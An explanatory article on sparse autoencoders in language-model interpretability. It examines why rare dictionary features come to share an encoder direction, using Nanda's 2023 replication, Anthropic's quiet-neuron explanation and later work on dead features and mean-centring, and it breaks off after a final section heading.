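# Telling artifacts from real structure when rare features in a sparse autoencoder share a direction

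## What is a learned feature dictionary, and what counts as an artifact in it?

A language model converts input text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its output (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a second, one-layer network that researchers train on those lists. It rebuilds each list as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that the entries will correspond to things the language model itself represents, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence.

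The dictionary's entries are directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found hundreds or thousands of entries in a single dictionary that almost never fire and all point the same way, although unrelated entries would be expected to point in unrelated directions. This pattern might reflect something the language model represents, or it might be a side effect of training the dictionary or of some uninteresting property of the activations. An artifact is a pattern in the dictionary that corresponds to nothing the model represents.

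### Superposition

The activations of one layer at one token (a word or a piece of one) form a vector x. If the layer has n neurons, x has n coordinates and can be pictured as a point in n-dimensional space. Interpreting x one neuron at a time fails badly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

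The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with five directions in a plane, arranged as a regular pentagon with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If the first two features are both present, the activation is the sum of their unit vectors. Projecting that sum onto the first direction gives 1.31, where the right answer is 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from the neighbour, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once. The number of directions that are all nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces also have far more room than a plane.

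A trained network doesn't come with a list of these directions, so researchers must infer them from its activations. It helps to distinguish model features, which are properties that the network itself represents and uses, from dictionary features, which are the learned units of a sparse autoencoder. Whether a given dictionary feature matches any model feature always has to be checked separately.

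### The autoencoder, step by step

Each dictionary feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a bias cᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. The autoencoder first subtracts from x a learned vector b, common to all features, and then computes how strongly each feature fires:

fᵢ = ReLU( eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

The dot product measures how far the shifted activation lies along the encoder vector. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature stays silent until the dot product exceeds −cᵢ, and the bias works as a threshold. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

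x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a large set of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the fᵢ multiplied by λ, a coefficient that the researcher chooses, and it pushes most fᵢ to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues also hold every decoder vector at length one. Without that constraint, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the fᵢ and lengthening the dᵢ to match, with no gain in sparsity. Their layer had 512 neurons, and they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors.

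In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher fixes the number of active features directly and the loss is the squared error alone. This removes the need to tune λ and avoids the penalty's bias, which shrinks every activation towards zero. A ReLU feature is inactive when its projection falls below its threshold, but a TopK feature can have a clearly positive projection on many tokens and still never fire, because k other features always have larger outputs.

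### One feature, two vectors

The encoder vector eᵢ and the decoder vector dᵢ need not be the same. The encoder vector, together with the bias and the competition, determines when the feature fires. When it fires, the feature adds the decoder vector to the reconstruction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore treat a dictionary feature as the pair of vectors, whereas earlier work usually identified it with the decoder vector alone.

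The pentagon shows why the two should differ. Reading along the first direction picked up 0.31 from the second feature, and an encoder vector tilted away from the second feature would pick up less. More generally, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits any linear reading into the signal, cross-talk from every other feature, and a residual. The cross-talk depends on the angles between the reading direction and the other features' directions, so turning the reading direction can reduce it without changing the representation.

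The standard measure of such angles is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the 2023 work in a comment published with it, found a median cosine of 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. But the two vectors line up closely in the autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models that Liu and Deng examined.

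Two dimensions are enough to show what this freedom allows. Set b to zero and take two dictionary features:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Bias | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (0.96, 0.28) | −2 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The encoder vectors of features A and B have a cosine of 0.96, so they are about 16 degrees apart, while the decoder vectors have a cosine of 0. On the activation (3, 0), A fires at 3 − 2 = 1 and B at 2.88 − 2 = 0.88. On (0, 3), neither fires, because the projections are 0 and 0.84 and the threshold is 2. It takes an input such as (1.9, 1) to separate them, where A's projection of 1.9 is just below the threshold and B's 2.104 is just above it. Yet when both fire on (3, 0), A adds (0.8, 0.6) to the reconstruction and B adds (0.528, −0.704). Whether A and B look like near-duplicates or unrelated features therefore depends on whether one compares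 their encoder vectors or their decoder vectors.

Real dictionaries depart from the matched case in both ways. Bricken and colleagues describe three features for different kinds of base64 strings (binary data written as text) whose decoder vectors are similar but whose encoder vectors are further apart, which helps keep the features distinct. The rare features that Nanda reported in 2023 have nearly the same encoder vector but different decoder vectors. Judging a dictionary by its decoder vectors, as much of the literature does, can be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a feature's decoder vector can be in the right place while its encoder almost never scores high enough to pass the TopK selection, so the feature practically never fires.

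### Rarity, angle and spread

The firing frequency of a dictionary feature, also called its density, is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. In the 2023 dictionaries, it typically ranges from one token in a thousand to one in a million. A rare feature fires on very few tokens (for Nanda, fewer than 1 in 10,000), and a dead feature never fires on the data examined. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. Whether a rare feature is mistaken for a dead one depends on the sample size. If a feature fires once in 10 million tokens on average, and its firings are independent, it has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of that size and so being counted as dead.

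The cosine between two unrelated vectors, taken as random unit vectors in n dimensions, has a typical size of 1/√n. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, the typical size is about 0.022, so even a cosine of 0.1 is four and a half times the typical value. But 10,000 random vectors form about 50 million pairs, and roughly three hundred of those would have a cosine above 0.1 or below -0.1 by chance. A cosine of 0.5 would practically never occur.

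Researchers use covariance for large groups, where pairwise cosines become unwieldy. If each point in a cloud is projected onto a direction, the variance of the results measures how widely the cloud spreads along that direction. For points with n coordinates, the covariance matrix is an n-by-n table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and it can be used to compute the variance in any direction. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. Its eigenvalue is the stretch factor, which equals the variance of the cloud along that direction. If two coordinates each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvectors are the two diagonals, with variance 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

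Two easily confused clouds of points matter in what follows. The activation cloud has a point for every token, its activation vector. The dictionary cloud has a point for every feature, its encoder or decoder vector. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that 4 of 4,096 eigenvectors account for 99% of the variance of the activation cloud in the genomic model Evo1. In the dictionary cloud, if a group of unit encoder vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction, their average squared projection onto it is 0.25, about 500 times the 1/2,048 expected for random vectors. This spread has to be measured from the origin, because the group's average contains the shared direction and subtracting it would hide that direction. Random vectors also produce unequal eigenvalues, within a range predicted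 by the Marchenko-Pastur law, a theorem about random matrices.

### Four origins of a shared direction

When many dictionary features share a direction, the cause can be chance, the training procedure alone, a real statistic of the activations that is not a model feature, or a model feature.

Given the numbers above, chance is easy to rule out for a large, tight group, but harder for a few weakly aligned features that somebody picked after looking through thousands. Good scores for the individual features do not rule out chance either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose encoder or decoder vectors they froze at random values or held close to them. These baselines scored 0.87 on a measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

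The training procedure can align features regardless of what the network represents. For example, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to point at inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, picking each input with probability proportional to its squared loss. If a few similar inputs dominated the loss, many reset features would start in nearly the same direction, and their alignment would be an artifact of the reset rule.

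The mean is the clearest example of an activation statistic that can make features share a direction. Simon and colleagues imagine a layer in which one coordinate sits near 1,000 on every token while the others vary by about 1. At the start of training, an encoder weight of +0.01 on that coordinate adds about 10 to a dictionary feature's pre-activation, so the feature fires on every token. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature never fires. Real layers behave similarly. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the size of the mean relative to the variation between tokens predicted the share of features dead at the start, with rank correlations of 0.82 for features whose pre-activations never exceed zero and 0.89 for features that never rank among the top K. In a layer with a large mean, a researcher who groups features by how often they fire is therefore partly grouping them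 by their angle to the mean, and should expect those that never fire to tilt in the same direction, away from the mean.

The length of the activation vector is another such statistic. Naihin and Stambler found in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) that ordinary autoencoders devote dictionary features to tokens with long activation vectors, even though the model's normalization removes that length before the next computation.

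Bricken and colleagues give evidence that their feature for Arabic script is a model feature. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and when they subtracted the feature's contribution, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. The second finding matters more because an autoencoder is trained only on activations. As they note, its features could in principle reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to what the network does.

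The question "Real or artifact?" is too coarse. The mean of the activations is real in that anyone can measure it, and it will still be there when a second autoencoder is trained from a different starting point. But it is the same on every token, so it carries no information about any particular token, and a cluster of features that merely follows it is an artifact in the sense used here. Two researchers could disagree about whether such a cluster is real and both be right, if one means the statistic and the other means the network's computation. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, from its statistical presence in the activations, through recovery of its direction, to a causal effect on behavior and finally an account that predicts the results of new interventions, and evidence at one level need not carry over to another.

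An artifact can also have more than one origin. Simon and colleagues found that dictionary features absorb a large mean much faster than the common vector b does, because the inputs multiply the encoder weights but not b. How much of the mean ends up in the features therefore depends partly on training.

Part of the problem is wasted dictionary capacity. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of their features die when they took no countermeasures, and they cite a dictionary of 34 million features with only 12 million alive. In a protein model, Simon and colleagues found that a dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts when they subtracted the mean first. Without that step, a dictionary four times the size captured 73.

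False claims about the network are the more serious problem. On synthetic data with 3,200 known directions of widely varying frequency, three of the four autoencoder designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining 71% of the variance, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still be mostly wrong. Such errors now matter in practice because, as Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's investigations of misbehaving models often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator who mistakes an artifact for a model feature will misjudge what the model was thinking.

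## What happened in the first known case of rare features sharing a direction?

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues published dictionaries that contained a group of features that almost never fired. Neel Nanda, whom they had invited to comment, trained a dictionary on a different model and found a similar group. He also noticed that nearly all of the group's encoder vectors pointed in the same direction, and he thought the direction represented something real in the model. Four months later, Anthropic explained this shared direction as a by-product of training, which fits most but not all of what Nanda saw.

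### The ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues judged each dictionary partly by a log-scale histogram of how often its features fired. Ideally, every feature would have been either meaningful or completely dead, but many of the histograms had two humps. In one run, the first hump lay around one firing per 100,000 tokens and the second around one per 10 million. On informal inspection, they found almost all the features in the first hump interpretable and almost none in the second, which they called the ultralow density cluster.

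The main dictionary had 4,096 features, of which 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left both groups out of their analysis. The problem was much worse in wider dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of short research notes, reports that most features in very wide dictionaries ended up in the cluster, which was an obstacle to building larger ones.

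When a dictionary had many features and a strong sparsity penalty, the two humps often overlapped. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also looking at each feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. Adding the decoder vector to an activation raises the encoder's reading by exactly this dot product, so a feature that detects and rebuilds the same signal should have a dot product near 1.

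They concluded that the cluster "appears to be an artifact of the autoencoder training process", though they were still looking for its source. They had also noticed that longer training turned more of these features into dead ones.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda gave the full account in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). The model had one layer of 2,048 neurons with the GELU activation function, a smoothed version of ReLU, and its training text was 80% web pages and 20% Python code. The two set-ups differed in several ways that affect the comparison:

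| | Bricken and colleagues, main dictionary | Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 512 | 2,048 |
| Dictionary features | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| Activation vectors used in training | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Cutoff for a rare feature | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Dead features | 4% | none |
| Rare features | 7% | about 60% |
| Features reset during training | those that had stopped firing | those below 1 in 100,000 |
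| Weights after a reset | copied from a badly reconstructed input | random |

Nanda suspected that the simpler reset rule made the share of rare features so much larger, but wasn't sure. The cutoffs also differ by a factor of 100, so the 7% and the 60% don't measure the same thing. In the run with humps at one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, Nanda's cutoff would have counted even the features in the interpretable hump as rare. But Nanda's histogram also had two distinct humps, and the cutoff fell between them.

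About 9,800 of the 16,384 features were rare. Nanda averaged their encoder vectors and found that 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the average. Any two vectors that close to the average have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with each other, whereas two random directions in this space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired at once.

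Unlike the encoder vectors, the decoder vectors did not share a direction. No single direction explained more than a very small part of their variance, and Anthropic later described them as indistinguishable from random. A reader of Nanda's post found this odd, because features that fire on the same inputs should need only one output vector. Nanda replied that they might not fire on quite the same inputs. Two features with the same encoder vector but different biases have different thresholds, so one fires on everything that activates the other and on some other inputs. Nanda said he was still confused by the result.

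The rare features contributed little to the reconstruction. Nanda ran the language model on reconstructed activations and measured how well it still predicted the next token, on a scale where the original activations score 100% and replacing them all with zeros scores 0%. Replacing every activation with the average one scored 25%. The full dictionary scored 92%, and removing the rare features lowered the score to 91%. This small drop is limited evidence that the rare features are useless, because the score is an average over all tokens. A feature for something as rare as Arabic script could matter a great deal on Arabic text and barely change the average.

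Nanda tried several ways of interpreting the direction. The texts that scored highest on it had no clear pattern, and edits that seemed to preserve the meaning made the score drop. The direction wasn't concentrated in a few neurons. Its effect on the model's output was spread over the vocabulary, though it tended somewhat to favour tokens that begin with a space. Nanda also reported that the direction was unrelated to the average activation, the main directions of variation in the activations, or unusually long activation vectors.

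### The second seed and the forbidden direction

Nanda trained a second autoencoder from a different random seed to find out whether the direction was an accident of one training run. Its rare features also shared a direction, and the cosine between the average rare-feature directions of the two autoencoders was 0.96. Nanda concluded that "it's a true thing about the model and not just an autoencoder artifact". His summary appeared on the same page as the paper by Bricken and colleagues, which called its own cluster an artifact in an appendix.

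The second run rules out chance, but Nanda changed only the autoencoder's seed. Both autoencoders learned from the same language model's activations, so any constant property of those activations, such as their mean or which neurons rarely respond, was the same in both runs. If training turns such a property into a shared direction, it will do so from any seed.

A direction can also recur without mattering to the model. Nanda pointed out that the 2,048 neurons feed into a space of only 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the dimensions of the activation space can't affect the model's output. An autoencoder trained on the activations can't distinguish these dimensions from the rest.

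Nanda then tried to remove the cluster, which took up 60% of the dictionary. He trained a new autoencoder, forcing the weights to stay at right angles to the shared direction after every step. It still formed a cluster of rare features that had substantial cosines with one another, but along a different direction. If the first direction had been a model feature that the dictionary was detecting thousands of times, blocking it should have removed the reason for the cluster. The result suggests that something in training makes rare features line up along whatever suitable direction is available.

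One reason for caution about the results is a bug that Nanda reported. The decoder vectors were supposed to keep a length of one, but the code only removed the part of each update that pointed along the vector and never reset the length afterwards, so the lengths drifted. Nanda warned that this may have affected other results. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so the bug can't have made scattered vectors look aligned, but it may have changed how they trained.

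The other caveat is that every 120 million tokens, Nanda gave new random weights to every feature that fired on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. He noted that these resets stop the autoencoder from learning any genuine feature rarer than that. At around 1.6 billion tokens, the rare features began to fire more often. At some point they passed the threshold and were no longer reset, and by the end of training most of them fired on between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens.

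Nanda's resets were random, so they can't have aligned the features as resets that copy badly reconstructed inputs could. If the rule was still resetting the rare features until about 1.6 billion tokens, their encoder vectors were random then and must have aligned during the last fifth of training.

### Features on their way to dying

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the rare features were still dying. When a useless feature fires, the sparsity penalty pushes it to fire less, and the reconstruction error pushes its decoder vector to harm the reconstruction less. But a feature's weights change only when it fires, so it gets fewer updates as it becomes rarer and can take a very long time to die completely. This explanation fits the earlier observation that longer training kills more of the cluster.

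The same pressure would explain the shared direction. If training only pushes a feature to fire as little as possible, there may be one best encoder vector, which keeps the feature below its threshold on nearly all activations. Every dying feature would then drift towards that vector wherever it started. The few inputs that still activate the feature would have nothing in common except exceeding the threshold, which would explain why Nanda could not interpret them. If there are several such vectors, forbidding one would move the features to another, as happened in the forbidden-direction run. The decoder vectors have no common target, so they stay scattered.

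The commenter checked the idea against the two quantities that Bricken and colleagues had used to separate the humps. In their plot, the features in the cluster had large negative biases, as expected if training was silencing them. Their dot products spread widely on both sides of zero, while those of ordinary features were close to 1. In Nanda's dictionary, the dot products looked much the same, but the rare features' biases were not especially negative.

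The hypothesis also implies that dying features should get steadily rarer and never settle at a stable frequency. The commenter proposed testing this by exempting a random subset of features from the resets and watching them. Nanda had already seen evidence against this prediction, because the rare features were becoming more active over the last several hundred million tokens. Nanda still found the argument persuasive, particularly its explanation of why standard methods for finding the main directions in the data had missed the shared direction.

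### Anthropic's explanation

In February 2024 Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan, who had co-written the original paper, published a more specific account among Anthropic's research notes. They found that the cluster's encoder vectors put nearly all their weight on a small number of neurons that are only weakly active over the whole dataset. Ordinary features put similar weights on these neurons, but they also have large weights on other neurons, where the rare features have almost none. On this account, the shared direction is present in almost every feature of the dictionary and stands out in the rare ones because they contain little else.

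They explained this in two steps. First, the rare features never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever they fired, training pushed their activation down, which shrank their weights on the more active neurons. Second, the remaining weights form the same pattern in every feature because the autoencoder subtracts a vector b from each activation. Anthropic calls this adding a pre-encoder bias of −b. Because of the subtraction, a neuron that is almost always near zero gives the encoder a nearly constant, nonzero input on every token.

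Suppose a neuron's activation stays near 0.01 and its entry in b is 0.11. The encoder then receives about −0.1 from this neuron on every token. A weight of +0.5, opposite in sign to the pre-encoder bias (−b), turns that into −0.05. A hundred such neurons together contribute −5, which has the same effect as lowering the feature's own bias by 5. Training that makes the feature fire less will therefore both lower its bias and increase these weights. The more active neurons' inputs change from token to token, so training pushes their weights less consistently. The constant inputs are the same for all features, so all the silenced features acquire the same pattern of weights.

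This explanation includes the commenter's claims that the features are useless and that training is silencing them, and it adds which neurons are involved and a reason for the signs. It also explains the second seed's result without any model feature, because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model and are the same in every run. Bricken and colleagues also initialized b to the geometric median of the activations, a kind of central point, which doesn't depend on the seed.

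This would also explain some of Nanda's other observations. If weights on the quiet neurons acted as part of the bias, the biases themselves would not need to be so negative. If some unusual text made those normally quiet neurons respond strongly, their positive weights would push thousands of rare features over their thresholds together, which may be what happened on the input that fired 95% of them.

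Anthropic concluded that the cluster was "just a problem" of the sparsity penalty killing features before they had reached a useful direction, a familiar difficulty in training sparse autoencoders. Simon and colleagues have since fixed a related problem, in which features are dead from the start, by subtracting the mean activation.

### Where the explanation and the observations disagree

Nanda found no link between the shared direction and the average activation, but this doesn't rule out an explanation based on constant inputs. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, for example, 100 quiet ones might average 0.01 and the rest 0.5. A direction with equal weights on the quiet neurons and zero on the others would then have a cosine of only 0.005 with the average activation, because the quiet neurons contribute almost nothing to the average's length. Methods that look for the directions of greatest variation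 would miss this direction for a similar reason.

The same example shows how Anthropic's "small number" of neurons and Nanda's finding that the direction is not sparse could both be right. When sorting the ordinary features, Nanda counted a vector as dense if its top ten neurons held less than about 35% of its squared length. A vector spread equally over 100 neurons has only 10% in its top ten, so it counts as dense even though it uses just a twentieth of the layer. The example does not show whether Nanda's direction is like this.

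The forbidden-direction run is harder to explain this way. If the shared direction is roughly the one that best uses the constant inputs from the quiet neurons, an encoder vector at right angles to it gets little or no extra negative bias from them. A new cluster would have to rely on other neurons, whose inputs are less steady. The commenter's more general version explains the run better, since several boundaries can have nearly all the data on one side. Neither version explains why the rare features started to fire more often late in training.

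A follow-up by Nanda gives the explanation some indirect support. On a two-layer model, autoencoders trained with the same settings had some truly dead features but few very rare ones. This time they were trained on the layer's output, where each coordinate mixes the contributions of many neurons, so there may have been no consistently quiet coordinates for the weights to settle on. But the model was also different, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

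The main gap in the evidence is that Anthropic tested the explanation on its own larger models, so applying it to Nanda's direction is an inference from what the three researchers saw elsewhere. The company also asked readers to treat the notes like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting. A direct check would take little work, because Nanda released two trained autoencoders and the language model is public. Someone could measure how active each of the 2,048 neurons is, see how much of the shared direction lies on the least active ones, and compare its signs on those neurons with those of b.

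## How does training push unrelated features towards one direction?

Anthropic's February 2024 explanation relies on quiet neurons, but the pressure behind it exists in any sparse autoencoder. Training weakens every feature that fires without improving the reconstruction. The inputs that cause this weakening all come from the same activations, so whatever they have in common can end up in the encoder vectors of thousands of features that began in unrelated directions.

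### The gradient of a useless feature

Let y = x − b be the encoder's input, and let r be the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. When feature i fires with strength fᵢ, the loss contains ‖r − fᵢdᵢ‖² + λfᵢ. Since the decoder vector has length one, the derivative with respect to fᵢ is

λ + 2fᵢ − 2 dᵢ · r

A useful feature's decoder vector points towards r, so the last term outweighs the other two and gradient descent raises the feature's activation, fᵢ. A useless feature's decoder vector has no consistent relation to r, so the last term averages to zero, the derivative is positive, and gradient descent lowers fᵢ. A TopK dictionary has no λ, but the term 2fᵢ still lowers a useless feature's activation.

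Gradient descent lowers fᵢ by subtracting ηy from the encoder vector and η from the bias, where η is a small number. On that input, the pre-activation (the encoder's output before ReLU) falls by η(‖y‖² + 1), with the ‖y‖² coming from the encoder vector and the 1 from the bias. If y has length 10, the encoder vector accounts for about 99% of the drop. This may be why the rare features in Nanda's dictionary did not have especially negative biases. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, reduce the imbalance but don't remove it, because the encoder vector has thousands of coordinates and the bias is a single number.

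When the feature doesn't fire, ReLU blocks the gradient, so a useless feature stops moving roughly where it falls silent.

### The direction that fires least

If silence is all that training asks of a useless feature, some encoder vectors provide it better than others. The calculation that follows is an idealisation and not a result from the literature. Suppose that y has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix S, and that a feature has encoder vector w and zero bias. Its pre-activation w · y is then also Gaussian, with mean w · m and variance wᵀSw, and the feature fires with probability

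P(fire) = Φ( w · m / √(wᵀSw) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. To fire as rarely as possible, the feature needs a mean pre-activation as many standard deviations below zero as it can get. If we rescale the space so that the activation cloud has equal variance in every direction, the fraction becomes the dot product of a unit vector with a fixed vector, which is smallest when the two are opposite. In the original coordinates this gives

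w ∝ −S⁻¹m

with a firing probability of Φ(−√(mᵀS⁻¹m)). If the neurons vary independently, S⁻¹m is just each neuron's mean divided by its variance, so the least-firing direction favours neurons with a steady offset and little variation.

Suppose an active neuron has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a quiet one has mean −0.1 and standard deviation 0.02. Dividing the means by the variances gives (1, −250). A feature fires least along the opposite direction, (−1, 250), which lies almost entirely on the quiet neuron. This direction has a cosine of −0.10 with the mean and −0.004 with the direction of greatest variance. A feature along it fires on about one in six million tokens, whereas one pointing directly away from the mean fires on 16%. Nanda's direction was likewise unrelated to the mean and to the main directions of variation.

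The penalty's gradient does push features this way. Averaged over all tokens, the change it makes to w is proportional to

−[ Φ(z) m + φ(z) Sw / √(wᵀSw) ]

where z is the fraction in the firing formula and φ is the Gaussian density. The first term points along −m for every feature. The second erodes the feature's own weights, fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most. The two can cancel only if Sw is proportional to −m, which is the least-firing direction again. In neuron terms, the weights on active neurons decay while the weights on quiet neurons grow against their constant input, and these are the two steps of Anthropic's explanation.

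The calculation makes a common drift likely, but it doesn't predict how tight the cluster will be. A feature may stop activating long before it reaches the optimum. Its initial random weights on low-variance neurons hardly decay, so it ends up near the shared direction only if the drift outgrows them. Its bias can also stop it from activating, whatever the direction of its encoder vector. Neuron activations also aren't Gaussian, and variance alone doesn't describe a neuron well if it has low activation on nearly every token but responds strongly to a few.

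The idealisation is more helpful with Nanda's forbidden-direction run, in which a second cluster formed after he had ruled out the first direction. Some vectors at right angles to S⁻¹m still have a negative dot product with m, unless m and S⁻¹m are parallel. They are parallel only if m is an eigenvector of S, in which case every remaining direction fires on half the tokens. Otherwise, the next-best direction can be almost as good. For example, with 50 quiet neurons like the one above and 50 noisier ones with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.05, the least-firing direction gives the two kinds weights in the ratio 250 to 40. A vector with weights of −1 on the first kind and 6.25 on the second is at right angles to it, yet its pre-activation averages about 12 standard deviations below zero. A second cluster could therefore use the same quiet neurons as the first, as long as their standard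 deviations differ enough.

All of this depends on m, the mean left after the autoencoder subtracts b. If b exactly equalled the mean of the activations, m would be zero and no direction would fire less than any other.

### Features that are dead before training starts

Simon and colleagues worked out what a large mean does to random encoder vectors before the first update. With all biases at zero, the pre-activation of a feature w splits into two parts:

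w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation. They call the first part the shift, which is the same on every token, and the second the signal, which varies with the input. They compare the two using the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ is the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations.

Random unit vectors in d dimensions have shifts that are roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across features. For a typical feature, the signal has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d across tokens. In a sample of N tokens the signal should reach about C of its own standard deviations once, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), or 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. A feature whose shift lies further than that below zero never fires. The dimension d cancels, and the expected share of such features is

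P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

In a TopK dictionary, a positive pre-activation is not enough. If γ is large, the k features with the largest shifts win on almost every token, and any other feature has to reach their level at least once. With n features in the dictionary and tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), the share of dead features becomes

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(tₖ − C/γ)

For γ = 15, C/γ is 0.284, so the first formula gives Φ(−0.284), or about 39%. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, tₖ is 2.42, so the second formula gives Φ(2.13), or about 98%. The protein models AlphaFold3 and ESM3 each have a layer with γ near 15, and in both layers about 98% of features were dead at the start. As γ grows without limit, the first result approaches 50% and the second approaches 99.2%.

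On real models, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the two death rates. The ReLU formula predicts too many dead features when the signal has heavy tails. In some ESM3 layers, the signal's maximum reaches 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 under the Gaussian formula, and 5–15% fewer features were dead than predicted. Large differences in the length of activation vectors can also distort the measurement. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, the correlation across layers was −0.61 until the researchers normalized each token.

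These dead features tilt only slightly away from the mean. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, in AlphaFold3's 384-dimensional activations, the features that are dead by ReLU at γ = 15 have an average cosine of about −0.05 with the mean. They receive no gradient through their own activations, so their encoder vectors stay where they started. This selection can't produce a cluster as tight as Nanda's, which requires features that fired and whose encoder vectors moved.

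The average of such a group can still be misleading. In a dictionary of 8,192 features, about 3,200 would be dead by ReLU. Averaging their encoder vectors cancels most of the random components but leaves the tilt. The average would therefore have a cosine of about 0.94 with the reversed mean, even though hardly any single feature points that way.

### How dead features revive, and how others die

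A dead feature can't change its own encoder vector, so it can fire only after something else changes. Simon and colleagues studied this on synthetic data with γ = 20. Features that were dead only because TopK didn't select them revived within about 200,000 steps, as the selected features weakened. Features whose pre-activations were always negative could revive only as b moved towards the mean, and they stayed dead when the researchers froze b. At γ = 30 and above, b had moved only 50–70% of the way there after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

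Meanwhile, other features died. The features best aligned with the mean fired on every token and quickly learned to reconstruct it, after which their activations shrank. This opened places among the top k, but the same downward pressure pushed some features below zero. In a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features that were dead because of TopK fell by 79 percentage points during this phase, while the share dead because of ReLU rose by 76. Unlike features that are dead from the start, some of these had fired and trained before they died. If a group of dead features has high cosines, such deaths during training are a more plausible source than deaths at the start.

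Adam can make the problem worse because it keeps running averages of past gradients, which go stale while a feature is inactive. If the feature then fires briefly, the stale averages can produce an oversized step that makes it inactive again.

### Subtracting the mean

If the shift causes features to die, removing it should prevent those deaths. Simon and colleagues initialised b at the centre of the activations, which removes the shift. The share of features dead at the start fell from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. After training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead in the ordinary dictionary and nearly none in the centred one. On synthetic data with γ = 40, the true directions had an average cosine of 0.97 with their best match in the centred dictionary, against 0.38 in the ordinary one. This is better evidence of cause than the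 correlations, because only the starting value of b differed.

The choice of centre matters in a few models. In the language model ModernBERT, a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Subtracting the arithmetic mean raised the share of dead features at one layer from 55% to 89%, while subtracting the geometric median, which those tokens hardly affect, reduced it to zero.

A cluster can still form later in training even if b is centred at the start. The 2023 dictionary by Bricken and colleagues also began with b at the geometric median, and it still developed its ultralow density cluster. In the idealised calculation, the common drift disappears when b exactly equals the mean, but b is a trained parameter and may move away from it. If the distribution is skewed, b also starts away from the mean, because the median and mean differ.

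Some features die for reasons unrelated to the mean. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, about 80% of the features in a centred Stable Diffusion dictionary died during training, although none were dead at the start. In the genomic model Evo1, centring reduced initial deaths only from 96% to 73%, and about 58% of features were still dead after training. Nearly all of Evo1's variance lies in four directions, so TopK almost always selects the few features that happen to align with them. Whitening the activations, which rescales them to have equal variance in every direction, reduced initial deaths to zero.

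### Two other accounts of feature death

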